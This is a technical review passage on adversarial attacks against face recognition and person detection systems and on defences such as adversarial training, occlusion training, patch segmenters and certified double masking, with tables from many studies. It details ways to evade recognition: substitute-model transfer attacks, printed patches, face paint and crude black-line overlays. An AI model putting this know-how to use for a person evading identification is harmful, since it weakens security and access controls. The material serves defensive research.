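Designers can also train a finished network on new attacks, but it may then become less accurate under the earlier ones. When Dai and colleagues continued training their l2 network on warping attacks alone, its accuracy under l2 attacks fell from 70% to 45%. When they then trained it on l-infinity attacks, its accuracy under warping fell from 55% to 11%. The penalty and continued training on the older attacks each reduced these losses. A company that retrained its face recognizer for patterned masks would therefore have to test it again with spectacle frames.

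### A mixture that covers unseen clothing

The best evidence that training on a mixture of attacks can protect against a new kind comes from detectors that find people in a scene. Li and colleagues trained a detector on optimised patches and faint whole-image perturbations, then tested it on an attack absent from training, patterned clothing that covers most of the body. The attackers had full access to each detector. The table gives detection scores out of 100 under attack for two kinds of clothing, one with a repeating pattern and one that resembles camouflage.

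| Training | Patch | Repeating pattern | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Whole-image perturbations only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Both, simply combined | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Both, attacking only the most sensitive squares of each patch | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Patch training alone gave almost no protection against the clothing. Simply adding patches to the whole-image perturbations improved the score against patches but lowered it against both kinds of clothing. Only the version that chose the most sensitive squares of each patch beat whole-image training on all three attacks, so the way attacks are combined matters as well as their number. Enlarging the training patches to bring them closer to the size of the clothing did not help. In a comparison with coarser squares, it reduced the score against the repeating pattern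 from 50.8 to 49.1, and then to 24.6.

As in *FACESEC*, the results depended on the network. Two other detectors trained with the full mixture scored 55.1 and 16.8 against the repeating pattern, and 26.0 and 56.8 against camouflage. One of them also resisted patches less well after whole-image training alone, its score falling from 53.9 to 29.9.

In this case, the main detector lost little accuracy on clean photographs, and training on the mixture took a modest 29% to 50% longer than training on whole-image perturbations alone. But those times exclude the adversarial training on ImageNet that the starting network had already gone through, which Li and colleagues consider necessary. A face recognizer would need its own robust starting point, and results from whole-body detectors don't show how well the same mixture would work on faces.

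## How much protection remains when the attacker knows less or must use a printed object?

Most of the attacks that defeated occlusion training and adversarial training relied on full (white-box) access to the defended network. Someone trying to get past a border gate or a street camera rarely has that access, and usually has to wear or hold a physical object. A defence that fails against white-box attacks may therefore still stop many real attempts. The number depends on how well an attack designed on one network works against another, and on how much of its effect remains after a camera captures it.

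### The RobFR benchmark of 2020

Yang and colleagues tested 15 undefended face recognizers, nine with defences, and two commercial services. In the white-box tests, they looked for the smallest perturbation that fooled each network on each pair of photographs. The table gives the median size of that perturbation for the most effective attack, on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The l-infinity columns give the largest change to any pixel value, and the l2 column gives the root-mean-square change. All six networks in the table use the ordinary classification loss or build on a network of similar accuracy.

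| Defence | Clean pairs correct (%) | Dodging, l-infinity | Impersonation, l-infinity | Dodging, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.78 |
| Fewer colour levels | 99.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.75 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 1.86 |
| PGD training | 91.3 | 10.3 | 10.2 | 2.06 |
| TRADES | 91.0 | 10.6 | 10.3 | 2.38 |

With adversarial training, the attacker had to make changes about six times as large under the l-infinity limit, which was used in training, and about three times as large under the l2 limit. Colour reduction and JPEG compression gave no protection against the best l2 attack. Athalye and colleagues broke random resizing by averaging over its randomness. The attacks tested here don't do this, so the results overstate the protection it gives.

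Yang and colleagues tested attacks made without access to the target only on undefended networks and commercial services, so RobFR doesn't show whether the defences protect better against such attacks. Perturbations of up to 8 steps, computed on public networks, succeeded against Microsoft's service in 76.7% of dodging attempts and 65.0% of impersonation attempts. Tencent's service resisted better. Attacks transferred well between networks with similar architectures or similar losses, and small networks designed for phones were the easiest targets.

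The transfer method uses an idea from random-occlusion training. In each round, it hides four small squares around randomly chosen facial landmarks before computing the gradient. Different recognizers rely on different parts of the face, so a perturbation that depends on one part may fail on another network. Hiding parts at random forces the attack to spread its effect across the face, just as it forces a network in training to use more of the face.

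### How an attacker adapts without access

An attacker who can't see the target can collect or train several substitutes and look for a perturbation that works on all of them. For dodging, with substitutes $F_1,\dots,F_K$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(F_k(x+M\delta),\,F_k(x)\big),$$

which pushes the embedding away from the attacker's own in every substitute at once. If the attacker knows that the target's designers used noise or occlusion in training, some substitutes can be trained in the same way. The attacker can also average each gradient over noisy copies of the picture. *The Ultimate Combo* (2023) proves that this makes the gradient change more slowly from point to point, so successive rounds agree better about which way to go. *Adv-TGD* (2026), a recent impersonation attack, still relies on a set of three substitute recognizers.

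In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2025) produced many substitute models from a single architecture. They trained one copy from its published weights and another from random weights, and saved versions of both during training. During the attack, they altered the substitutes' internal activity so that only a stronger perturbation would fool them.

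The table compares the impersonation success rates, in percent, of the paper's attack and the best earlier method tested. Perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 10 steps, and the match threshold gave a false acceptance rate of one in 1,000. All attacks started from MobileFace, a small recognizer for phones.

| Target | Earlier attack, ordinary target | Earlier attack, adversarially trained target | New attack, ordinary target | New attack, adversarially trained target |
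|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 67.7 | 55.4 |
| IRSE50 | 97.3 | 18.2 | 98.2 | 66.4 |
| FaceNet | 32.9 | 10.2 | 90.8 | 42.6 |

Adversarial training cut the earlier attack's success rate against IRSE50 from 97% to 18%, but the new attack still succeeded in two thirds of attempts. The defence still helped, especially for FaceNet, but far less than the earlier result suggested. Most of the new attack's improvement came from better substitutes. On adversarially trained targets, the average success rate was 5% with the single original network, 33% with the saved versions, and 59% when the attack also made those versions harder to fool.

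Evidence from detectors of AI-generated faces supports the same caution. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested 3,540 pairings of substitute and target among 60 such detectors. An attack's success depended on how well the substitute, the attack and the target matched, so a low success rate with one substitute, or a low average over many, could hide a serious weakness. The paper concludes that hiding a network's details does not make it robust.

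### Should the attacker copy the defence?

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) tested whether an attacker's substitute models should share the target's defence, using nine transfer attacks on 181 classifiers of everyday objects. Against undefended targets, undefended substitutes lowered accuracy by 49 percentage points more than defended ones on CIFAR-10 and 25 points more on ImageNet. Against defended targets, defended substitutes did better, by about 5 points on CIFAR-10 and about 2 on ImageNet.

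These smaller differences can still matter, because transfer attacks do little harm to defended networks in the first place. Fenaux and colleagues calculate that tests using only undefended substitutes can understate the harm by a factor of up to 3.73. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that breaching one defence can leave related ones vulnerable. Hiding whether a recognizer is defended therefore gives some protection, but an unsure attacker can use both defended and undefended substitutes.

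An attacker who imitates the defence can also do worse than one who doesn't. *Output Randomization* (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with strong noise on its outputs, then attacked it using substitutes with the same architecture and training pictures. The attack worked very well when the substitute was trained without noise, and much less well when it copied the noise. This may not apply to ordinary noise training, which adds noise to the pictures instead of the outputs. Still, a defence tested only with noise-trained substitutes might look strong just because the substitutes were poor.

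No published study seems to have compared transfer attacks on face recognizers trained with random noise or occlusion and on otherwise identical ones trained without it. The nearest evidence on noise comes from ImageNet. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (2020) reports that input clean-up generally lowered the error rate under transfer attacks by only 5% to 10%. Adversarially trained networks resisted the attacks strongly. Randomized smoothing also generally kept the error rate low, but that result doesn't show what noise training would achieve alone.

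### A contest with fixed attacks

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested defended face recognizers without giving the attacker access to them. The organisers computed the optimised attacks on a public ArcFace network. Contestants received examples of ten attacks. The final test used four attacks, including three that the contestants had not been given, and comprised 44,000 dodging attempts and 220,000 impersonation attempts.

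Two of the four methods used no optimisation. One drew a grid of black lines over the face, and the other altered the most significant bits of pixel values, similar to the damage Goswami and colleagues tried in 2018. The other two methods followed gradients on the substitute. One computed them over several rescaled copies of the picture, and the other worked in small regions. The table gives attack success rates in percent, except for the first row, which gives the error rate on clean pairs at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.

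| Test | Winner: FaceNet with blurred input | Second: image restoration, then recognition | Last: PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors without an attack | 4.1 | 12.9 | 39.2 |
| Dodging, black grid | 71.1 | 73.2 | 53.8 |
| Dodging, altered bits | 81.8 | 99.95 | 95.0 |
| Dodging, small regions | 40.6 | 27.6 | 41.2 |
| Dodging, rescaled copies | 14.0 | 20.8 | 41.3 |
| Impersonation, small regions | 19.8 | 13.9 | 46.8 |
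| Impersonation, rescaled copies | 6.1 | 10.9 | 47.1 |

The crude damage worked far better against the winner than the optimised perturbations did. An attacker can draw black lines without a substitute model or any knowledge of the target, so preparing a network for random damage can improve security even if it does little against a white-box attacker. Noise and occlusion training could include both kinds of damage, but the contestants' examples contained neither. A person would immediately notice the lines, so this matters most where nobody looks at the pictures.

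The last-placed entry is weak evidence about adversarial training. Its network was wrong on 39% of clean pairs, when guessing would be wrong on 50%, and the gradient attacks raised its error rates by only a few percentage points. Tremoço and colleagues attribute its poor result to how the team implemented the method and to a mismatch with the test attacks.

The winner's blur may also have looked stronger than it was, because the organisers computed the attacks without accounting for it. LowKey, an attack that Croft and colleagues used later that year, already includes a blurred copy of the picture in its objective. The gradient attacks would probably have succeeded more often if the test had let attackers respond to each entry.

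### Unknown detectors and crops

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker guesses the wrong face detector. The study gave the attacker full access to an ArcFace network and varied the detector among seven common ones, using 3,000 pictures of 300 celebrities.

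Dodging attacks succeeded almost every time when the attacker used the same face detector as the target system. With the worst-matched detectors, the success rate fell from 100% to 22%. The mismatch had little effect when the detectors cropped faces similarly, and perturbations computed with MTCNN still worked 98% to 99% of the time on systems using RetinaFace or YOLO. The method used to shrink the image hardly mattered. Even when the detectors matched, the perturbation could slightly shift the detected position of the face, which made the attack less effective.

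Croft and colleagues then averaged the attack over several detectors and ways of resizing. This raised LowKey's success rate from 66% to 90% against the detector that had most weakened the attack computed with MTCNN. Keeping an unusual crop secret therefore gives little protection, at least if the crop comes from a well-known detector that the attacker can include. The study's threshold allowed a false acceptance rate of 5%, so more of the weakened attacks would probably succeed at a border gate's stricter settings.

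### Paint, paper and screens

Sharif and colleagues gave their spectacle frames strong colours because faint perturbations were lost in printing. Even strong patterns can lose much of their effect when printed and captured by a camera.

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested face-paint patterns designed to evade recognition by many networks. They first used an image generator to add the patterns to photographs, then painted them on the faces of 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs in five poses at two distances. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten recognizers.

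| Pictures | Random pattern | Best optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 88.0 | 26.2 |
| Real painted faces | 94.9 | 80.2 |

Without paint, the recognizers averaged 99.5% accuracy on the volunteers. Random paint lowered this by about 5 percentage points and the optimised pattern by another 15, far less than the generated pictures had suggested. But accuracy varied widely between networks. With the optimised pattern, one FaceNet network got only 48.7% right, while a small ArcFace-style network got 97.2%. The photographs were sharp and evenly lit, which makes recognition easier. Several volunteers reported that their phones would not unlock while they wore a pattern. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect that phones use a stricter threshold.

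*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* shows more clearly how much of a transferred attack comes from its pattern. It optimises a forehead patch using only the similarity scores of an ArcFace network, then compares the patch with a plain rectangle (grey according to the results table, random noise according to the text) and a piece of another person's forehead. The table gives dodging success rates in percent on digital LFW photographs.

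| Patch | ArcFace, used to design the patch | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rectangle | 2.3 | 15.9 | 29.4 |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7 | 68.2 | 58.1 |
| Optimised patch | 80.7 | 86.4 | 98.9 |

On ArcFace, the optimised pattern caused almost all the damage. On FaceNet, a piece of someone else's forehead succeeded in 68% of cases without optimisation, which added only 18 percentage points. Apparently successful transfer may therefore largely reflect a weakness to ordinary occlusion with realistic content. Random-occlusion training could plausibly reduce this weakness, and so help more against transferred patches than white-box tests suggest. Nobody appears to have tested this by attacking an occlusion-trained FaceNet with the same three patches.

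Ten participants then wore the printed patch while walking towards a camera, indoors and in daylight. In each 60-second video, the researchers counted the frames in which the system identified the wrong person. The rates were 63% to 72% for ArcFace and 92% to 99% for FaceNet, depending on the light and the gallery. But the reported results include no control with a plain patch or no patch, so they don't show how many of these errors the pattern caused. The participants moved their heads by at most 15 degrees, and a guard would easily notice the patch.

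Per-frame error rates also exaggerate how well a person can hide. If ArcFace is wrong in 65% of frames, it is still right in 35%, and one correct match may be enough to raise an alarm. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises physical tests of patches for relying on such rates and on isolated successes, neither of which allows a fair comparison.

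*From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on a commercial face recognition camera and measured success per whole attempt. Five volunteers held a phone near the mouth, and its screen showed a pattern computed on three public recognizers. In 125 trials per method, two versions of the paper's new attack succeeded 48% and 56% of the time, and three earlier attacks 24% to 28%. A black, white or random screen did not prevent recognition, although the paper gives no success rates for these controls. The camera's defences, if any, are unknown, but keeping its workings secret did not by itself stop the attack.

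### What is a higher cost to the attacker worth?

A defence that lowers the success rate of each attempt is worth more in some places than in others. At a locked door or in an online identity check, an intruder has to impersonate someone and needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the system allows *n* attempts, the chance of getting in is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With five attempts, lowering *p* from 20% to 5% reduces this chance from 67% to 23%. Without a limit on attempts, even a small *p* eventually lets the attacker in, so the defence also needs a lockout.

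Rate limits alone do little against an attacker who learns from similarity scores. Designing the forehead patch took roughly 10,000 to 20,000 queries, which would take 17 to 33 minutes at the default limit of ten per second on Microsoft's paid face service. A door that locks after five failures prevents this kind of search, but an attacker with substitute models can prepare the attack elsewhere and try the door only once.

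Protection also depends on whether the attacker can submit a digital image. If an online check accepts uploaded pictures, an attacker can use the digital perturbations of Zhou and colleagues, which achieved impersonation in 43% to 72% of attempts even on adversarially trained networks. At a door camera, the attacker has to wear or show something physical. In Tong and colleagues' test, wearable patterns computed without knowledge of a closed-set network achieved impersonation at most 2% of the time, even when the network was undefended. The trials with paint, paper and screens all measured dodging, so they don't show how often an outsider could impersonate someone at a real door.

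A person trying to stay unrecognized under surveillance has to evade every camera. If each of *m* cameras independently fails to recognize them with probability *q*, their chance of evading all of them is $q^m$. With 20 cameras, lowering *q* from 95% to 80% cuts this chance from 36% to about 1%. A defence that usually fails at a single camera could therefore still be useful across a network.

Real cameras don't fail independently, though. If they all run the same recognizer, a pattern that beats one will probably beat many of the others, so extra cameras help less. Using different recognizers would make a single pattern less reliable. A stricter threshold, which operators may need to avoid false alarms when the gallery is large, also makes dodging easier.

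Borsukiewicz and colleagues also point out that covering the face usually gives better anonymity than an optimised pattern. Where people can wear masks or scarves, making it harder to evade recognition with a pattern does little to help the operator of a surveillance system, because anyone who wants to hide can more easily cover their face.

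## Can occlusion training support defences that mask out the attacked area?

Random-occlusion training barely helped against white-box patches because the attacker's pattern still reached the recognizer. Some defences cover the suspected patch with a blank area first, so the recognizer has to identify the person from the rest of the face. Random-occlusion training prepares a network for this task, so it may be useful as part of such a defence.

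The system also has to decide where to put the mask. It can use a second network to look for the patch, or it can try masks all over the image and compare the results.

### A network that finds the patch

RADAP, the defence that Liu and colleagues designed for faces, uses a segmenter, a network that decides for every pixel whether it belongs to a patch. Building and using the defence takes five steps:

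1. Draw random shapes. The software fills a grid with random numbers, treats them as the strengths of waves of different frequencies, weakens the fine waves, and adds everything up. The result is a cloudy grey picture, and its brightest pixels form the shape.
2. Train the recognizer on faces covered with such shapes. This is FCutout.
3. Make adversarial patches in the same kinds of shapes, covering 2% to 30% of the picture. PGD optimises their content against the recognizer for a random number of rounds between 1 and 1,000.
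4. Train the segmenter to find these patches, with extra weight on pixels near their edges.
5. During recognition, cover everything that the segmenter marks.

Liu and colleagues also covered the patch using its true position, as a perfect segmenter would, to measure what occlusion training contributes. The table gives the percentage of faces the recognizer identified correctly among 100 people when the attacker tried to dodge recognition but did not attack the segmenter.

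| Cover | Training of the recognizer | Spectacles | Stickers | Respirator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | FCutout | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| True patch area | Ordinary | 64.2 | 83.0 | 62.0 |
| True patch area | Cutout | 88.7 | 90.8 | 83.1 |
| True patch area | FCutout | 91.4 | 92.6 | 87.5 |
| Area found by the segmenter | Ordinary | 63.8 | 83.0 | 61.9 |
| Area found by the segmenter | FCutout | 91.4 | 92.6 | 87.5 |

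Occlusion training raises accuracy against adversarial spectacles by 27 percentage points when a cover hides their pattern, but doesn't help without the cover. Plain Cutout gives most of this gain. With FCutout, the recognizer is almost as accurate on faces with covered spectacles as on clean faces, where it scores 94.1%.

Masking with the segmenter's output worked about as well as masking with the true position, even for shapes absent from its training data. A segmenter trained on rectangular patches without extra weight on edges reached only 78.6% against spectacles. Adding either varied shapes or the edge weighting raised this above 90%, and using both gave little further improvement.

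Liu and colleagues trained their segmenter only on patches made for dodging one small closed-set network, but it also worked against impersonation and for other networks. They then used it with five open-set recognizers without retraining it. At a false acceptance rate of one in 1,000, the recognizers accepted between 80% and 99% of genuine pairs under the spectacles attack, and between 66% and 96% under the respirator attack.

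### Attacking the segmenter too

An attacker who knows about the segmenter can optimise a pattern that fools both networks. Liu and colleagues' adaptive attack replaced the segmenter's final hard cutoff with a smooth curve when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell from 91.4% to 16.5% under the spectacles attack and from 87.5% to 4.6% under the respirator attack.

The defence adds a step called split and fill to counter attackers who make the segmenter miss part of a patch. It divides the 112 by 112 pixel crop into 64 squares of 14 by 14 pixels and covers a whole square if the segmenter marks more than 14 of its 196 pixels. With this step, accuracy under the adaptive attack was 82.9% for spectacles and 81.8% for the respirator. The larger covers also hide more of the face, which lowered accuracy under the ordinary spectacles attack from 91.4% to 84.7%.

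These adaptive results need a re-test. Liu and colleagues present split and fill as a remedy for gradient masking, but counting marked pixels adds another hard cutoff, and they describe no smooth replacement for it. Accuracy was within two percentage points of its level under the ordinary attack for all three wearable shapes. This could mean that the defence is strong, but the attack may also have had no useful gradient through the counting step. Liu and colleagues also kept the limit on pixel changes from their other tests and ran the adaptive attack only for dodging a closed-set system.

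### When the cover helps the attacker

A defence that covers the wrong part of a face can itself prevent recognition. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared several defences for an ArcFace network against spectacle-shaped patches that covered 8% of the picture. The faces were reconstructed in 3D from celebrity photographs so that a simulated camera could view them from different angles.

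Two of the defences use the same segmenter. PatchZero repaints the pixels the segmenter marks, while SAC ("segment and complete") first extends the marked area into larger squares. The researchers trained one version of the segmenter on patches of random noise and another on optimised patches. The table gives attack success rates in percent on 100 pairs. The pixel attack optimises each colour separately, and the generator attack searches among patterns that an image generator can produce. "Worst" is the most successful attack tried, including adaptive ones.

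| Defence | Impersonation, pixel | Impersonation, generator | Impersonation, worst | Dodging, pixel | Dodging, generator | Dodging, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| DOA | 90 | 97 | 97 | 67 | 88 | 96 |
| SAC, noise patches | 9 | 68 | 68 | 73 | 93 | 93 |
| SAC, optimised patches | 3 | 19 | 52 | 79 | 80 | 86 |
| PatchZero, noise patches | 5 | 59 | 93 | 8 | 58 | 90 |
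| PatchZero, optimised patches | 3 | 19 | 99 | 6 | 14 | 98 |
| REIN-EAD | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 14 |

SAC with the better segmenter stopped nearly all impersonation by the pixel attack, but 79% of dodging attempts still succeeded. Yang and colleagues explain that SAC covers the eyes and nose more often with this segmenter, so the recognizer can't identify the person. They give an example but don't count how often this happens. The results for PatchZero support their explanation, because it uses the same segmenter without SAC's larger squares and only 6% of dodging attempts against it succeeded.

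Masking out the attack pattern stops an impersonator, because the system no longer finds a match. A dodger, however, succeeds whenever the system fails to find a match, even if the defence caused the failure. Masking defences therefore need separate tests for impersonation and dodging, and the recognizer needs training on faces with covered eyes. Yang and colleagues describe retraining the segmenter but not the recognizer. In Liu and colleagues' test, Cutout training raised SAC's accuracy from 49% to 79% under the respirator attack, but only from 4% to 31% under the spectacles attack.

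PatchZero's results also show how much an adaptive attacker can weaken a segmenter. Against PatchZero's best version, 3% to 19% of impersonation attempts succeeded in the two listed white-box attacks, but 99% succeeded in the worst case.

REIN-EAD, the defence that Yang and colleagues propose, takes 16 views of the face from different angles instead of masking any of it. The camera turns by up to about 20 degrees sideways and 14 degrees up or down. After each view, one part of the network merges the new embedding with the earlier ones, and another part chooses the next angle. Training rewards a movement when it lowers the recognition loss. The training views include patches computed in advance with PGD, so the network can learn to rely less on the patch and more on the rest of the face.

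Attack success rates against REIN-EAD are the lowest in the table, but the evidence comes from a simulation. The researchers could follow the gradient through every step only in an earlier, four-view version, because 16 views needed too much memory. For REIN-EAD, they averaged over random camera movements or attacked its two parts separately, so a complete white-box attack remains untested. The success rate for dodging with a stronger pattern that allowed for changes of angle rose from 14% to 34% when the patch grew from 8% to 12% of the picture.

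### Double masking and its proof

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) found that simple white-box attacks easily broke most defences that clean up patches before recognition, and proposed the first patch defence with a proof of robustness. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) made such proofs possible for any image classifier. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends PatchCleanser to images with several labels, still calls it the state of the art for images with one label.

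The method, called double masking, does not look for the patch. It uses a fixed set of blank masks, chosen so that at least one of them completely covers any patch of a given size, wherever the attacker puts it. For each new picture, the system does the following:

1. Apply each mask in turn and record the recognizer's answer. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, find the most common answer. Take each mask that led to a different answer, keep it in place, and add every mask in the set as a second cover.
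3. If one of these masks gives the same answer as before with every second cover, return that answer.
4. If none does, return the most common answer from step 1.

Before an attack, the evaluator checks whether the recognizer answers "Anna" for a clean, labelled photograph of Anna under every mask and every pair of masks. Xiang and colleagues prove that if it does, no patch of the permitted size can change the system's answer.

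Suppose the attacker adds a patch to this photograph, and call a mask that covers the whole patch *C*. With *C* in place, the attacked picture is identical to the clean photograph with *C* in place, so the answer is "Anna". A wrong name would have to come out of step 1, 3 or 4, and each is impossible:

- **Step 1** returns a name only if all masks agree, but *C* gives "Anna".
- **Step 3** returns a wrong name only if that name survives every second cover. One of those covers is *C*, which removes the patch and leaves the clean photograph under two masks. The answer is then "Anna", so the wrong name does not survive.
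- **Step 4** returns a wrong name only if that name was the most common answer. But then *C* gave a different answer, "Anna", and step 2 examined it. With *C* in place the patch is gone, so every second cover also gives "Anna", and step 3 would already have returned her name.

The proof holds regardless of the attacker's knowledge or computing time. Unlike the guarantee from randomized smoothing, it also holds no matter how much the patch changes the pixels it covers.

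The certificate requires a clean, labelled photograph, which the system does not have when a stranger stands in front of the camera. Certified accuracy, the share of test photographs that pass, therefore estimates how well the system will do under attack but does not guarantee any particular decision. Xiang and colleagues compared certified accuracy with accuracy under real attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The defended network got 77.2% right under a short attack and 69.9% under a longer one that tried more positions. Its certified accuracy, a lower bound on both, was 63.6%.

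### The masks for a face crop

Consider a face crop *n* = 112 pixels wide, a square patch *p* = 20 pixels wide, and *k* = 6 mask positions along each side. Xiang and colleagues calculate the distance *s* between neighbouring masks and the width *m* of each mask as

$$s=\left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\right\rceil,\qquad m=p+s-1.$$

The brackets mean rounding up. Here 93/6 is 15.5, so *s* is 16 and *m* is 35. The masks start at pixels 0, 16, 32, 48, 64 and 77. The last one is moved in so that it ends at the edge of the picture. A patch that starts anywhere from pixel 0 to 15 fits inside the first mask, one that starts anywhere from 16 to 31 fits inside the second, and so on up to pixel 92, the last place a patch can start.

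Six mask positions in each direction give 36 masks, which form 630 pairs. The evaluator runs one check for each single mask and each pair, or 666 per photograph. The patch covers 3.2% of the crop and each mask covers 9.8%, so two masks that do not overlap hide almost a fifth of the crop. A photograph is certified only if every check passes. For a face, the hardest pairs are probably those that cover both eyes.

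### How occlusion training raises the certified share

How many photographs pass depends on how well the recognizer copes with blank masks. Xiang and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers with Cutout, placing two blank squares of 128 by 128 pixels at random on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. The table gives certified accuracy in percent with and without this training, for patches covering 2% to 2.4% of the picture. ResNet is a standard convolutional network, and ViT is a transformer that processes the picture as a set of blocks.

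| Pictures | ResNet, ordinary | ResNet, Cutout | ViT, ordinary | ViT, Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.9 | 65.3 | 18.4 | 71.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.4 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.8 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 69.2 |
| Flowers | 61.0 | 84.8 | 96.3 | 98.0 |
| ImageNet | 41.6 | 53.0 | 59.4 | 62.1 |

The share of house-number pictures certified with the ResNet rose from almost none to nearly two thirds, although the network's accuracy on clean pictures barely changed (96.6% against 96.9%). Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a network will work with double masking.

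Placing occlusions at random during training can work here because the defender, not the attacker, chooses the masks and their content. Only 666 mask combinations matter in the example above, and random placement can produce occlusions similar to most of them.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, trained classifiers on pictures partly covered by the defence's own masks. Each training picture had a random pair of the 36 masks, and half the time one of the two came from the 16 nearest the centre. The classifiers had to tell apart 43 kinds of German traffic sign, with patches covering 2.4% of the picture. The table gives percentages for 2,000 test pictures.

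| Network and training | Clean, with defence | Attacked, with defence | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 93.8 | 72.8 | 1.7 |
| Small network, mask-aware | 93.2 | 80.9 | 53.5 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 96.1 | 74.6 | 4.8 |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 93.7 | 85.7 | 60.0 |

A heat map of errors shows why the starting point was low. The small network was wrong about 3% of the time when the mask was at the border, but 50% to 59% of the time when it was over the centre. With the digits covered, a 30 sign looks like a 50 or an 80, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs received a certificate. Mask-aware training largely removed this weakness, so the networks must have learned to use whatever part of the symbol was still visible.

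The gain over the original method is probably smaller than the table suggests. Saxena and colleagues call the ordinarily trained network "original PatchCleanser", but Xiang and colleagues' original version used Cutout by default, and Cutout alone had a similarly large effect on house numbers. Saxena and colleagues trained each network once and did not test the preference for central masks separately. The attack in the middle column targeted the undefended network, so only the certified column covers adaptive attackers.

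*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* compares ways of masking training images, though not on faces. One of them, Greedy Cutout, finds the mask that raises the loss most, then adds the second mask that raises it most. For a ViT on ImageNet and patches covering 3% of the image, certified accuracy was 58.1% with Cutout, 58.3% with random masks from the defence's own set, and 62.3% with Greedy Cutout. A faster version tries nine large masks first, then smaller ones only inside the worst of them. This takes 26 forward passes per training image, compared with 666 for trying every pair of masks. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the faster version reached 84.3%, and trying every pair reached 85.1%.

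Choosing the hardest masks therefore seems to help more than copying the defence's masks exactly. Accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell by about one percentage point. For faces, a search for the hardest masks would probably often pick ones that cover the eyes, without the designer having to specify it.

### Size, shape and time

The defender has to choose the largest patch size to defend against in advance, and the proof fails if the attacker uses a bigger patch. Bigger patches also require bigger masks. On ImageNet, certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a patch covering 8% of the picture and to 20.5% for one covering a quarter. On a 112 by 112 pixel face crop, a square patch covering a quarter of the image is 56 pixels wide and has about the same area as the face masks in *FACESEC*. The formula then gives defence masks 65 pixels wide, and two of them can hide nearly two thirds of the crop.

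The shape and number of attacked areas also matter. A rectangular mask that covers a pair of spectacle frames also covers both eyes. The defender could use frame-shaped masks, but would need others for other objects. Xiang and colleagues showed that six mask shapes can cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the picture, but defending against all these rectangles lowered certified accuracy on ImageNet from 68.2% to 49.8%. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two separate patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%. Stickers on the forehead and both cheeks would be three patches. With 36 masks, defending against even two patches means checking every combination of up to four masks, which is 66,711 combinations per photograph.

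Liu and colleagues tested double masking on their 100-person task. It identified 63.2% of faces with stickers, but only 5.2% with spectacles and 0.4% with a respirator. They attribute such failures to large patches and intricate shapes. They report no certified share. Double masking has the same figures in their ordinary and adaptive tests, so they seem not to have designed a separate attack on it, and the result for stickers may be too high.

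Each clean picture takes at least 36 runs of the network, and a disputed one takes more. A ViT on a graphics card of the time averaged 672 milliseconds per ImageNet picture, compared with 17 without the defence. Using only four masks reduced this to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy from 62.2% to 44.3%. The delay might be acceptable on a phone, but a system that searches for many faces in live video would need far more hardware.

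### From a list of names to a match threshold

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems (2024)* lists double masking and several older methods among the certified defences available for face recognition. None of them seems to have a published figure for the share of face images it can certify against patches. The results for classifying objects, signs and digits may not carry over to faces, which all have the same layout and differ mainly in a few small regions. A dog's body is still visible when its head is covered, but two people with covered eyes may look much alike, especially among thousands of candidates.

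Xiang and colleagues also wrote their proof for classifiers that choose from a list, while an open-set recognizer compares embeddings with a threshold. In principle, the proof carries over, because for a fixed reference picture and threshold the recognizer has two possible answers, "match" and "no match", and the proof does not depend on how it reaches them. If Anna's photograph matches her reference under all 666 combinations, no permitted patch can make the system reject her, and no permitted patch can get an impostor accepted if the impostor's photograph fails to match under all 666. A search through a gallery could work the same way, but adding a new person might invalidate the certificate.

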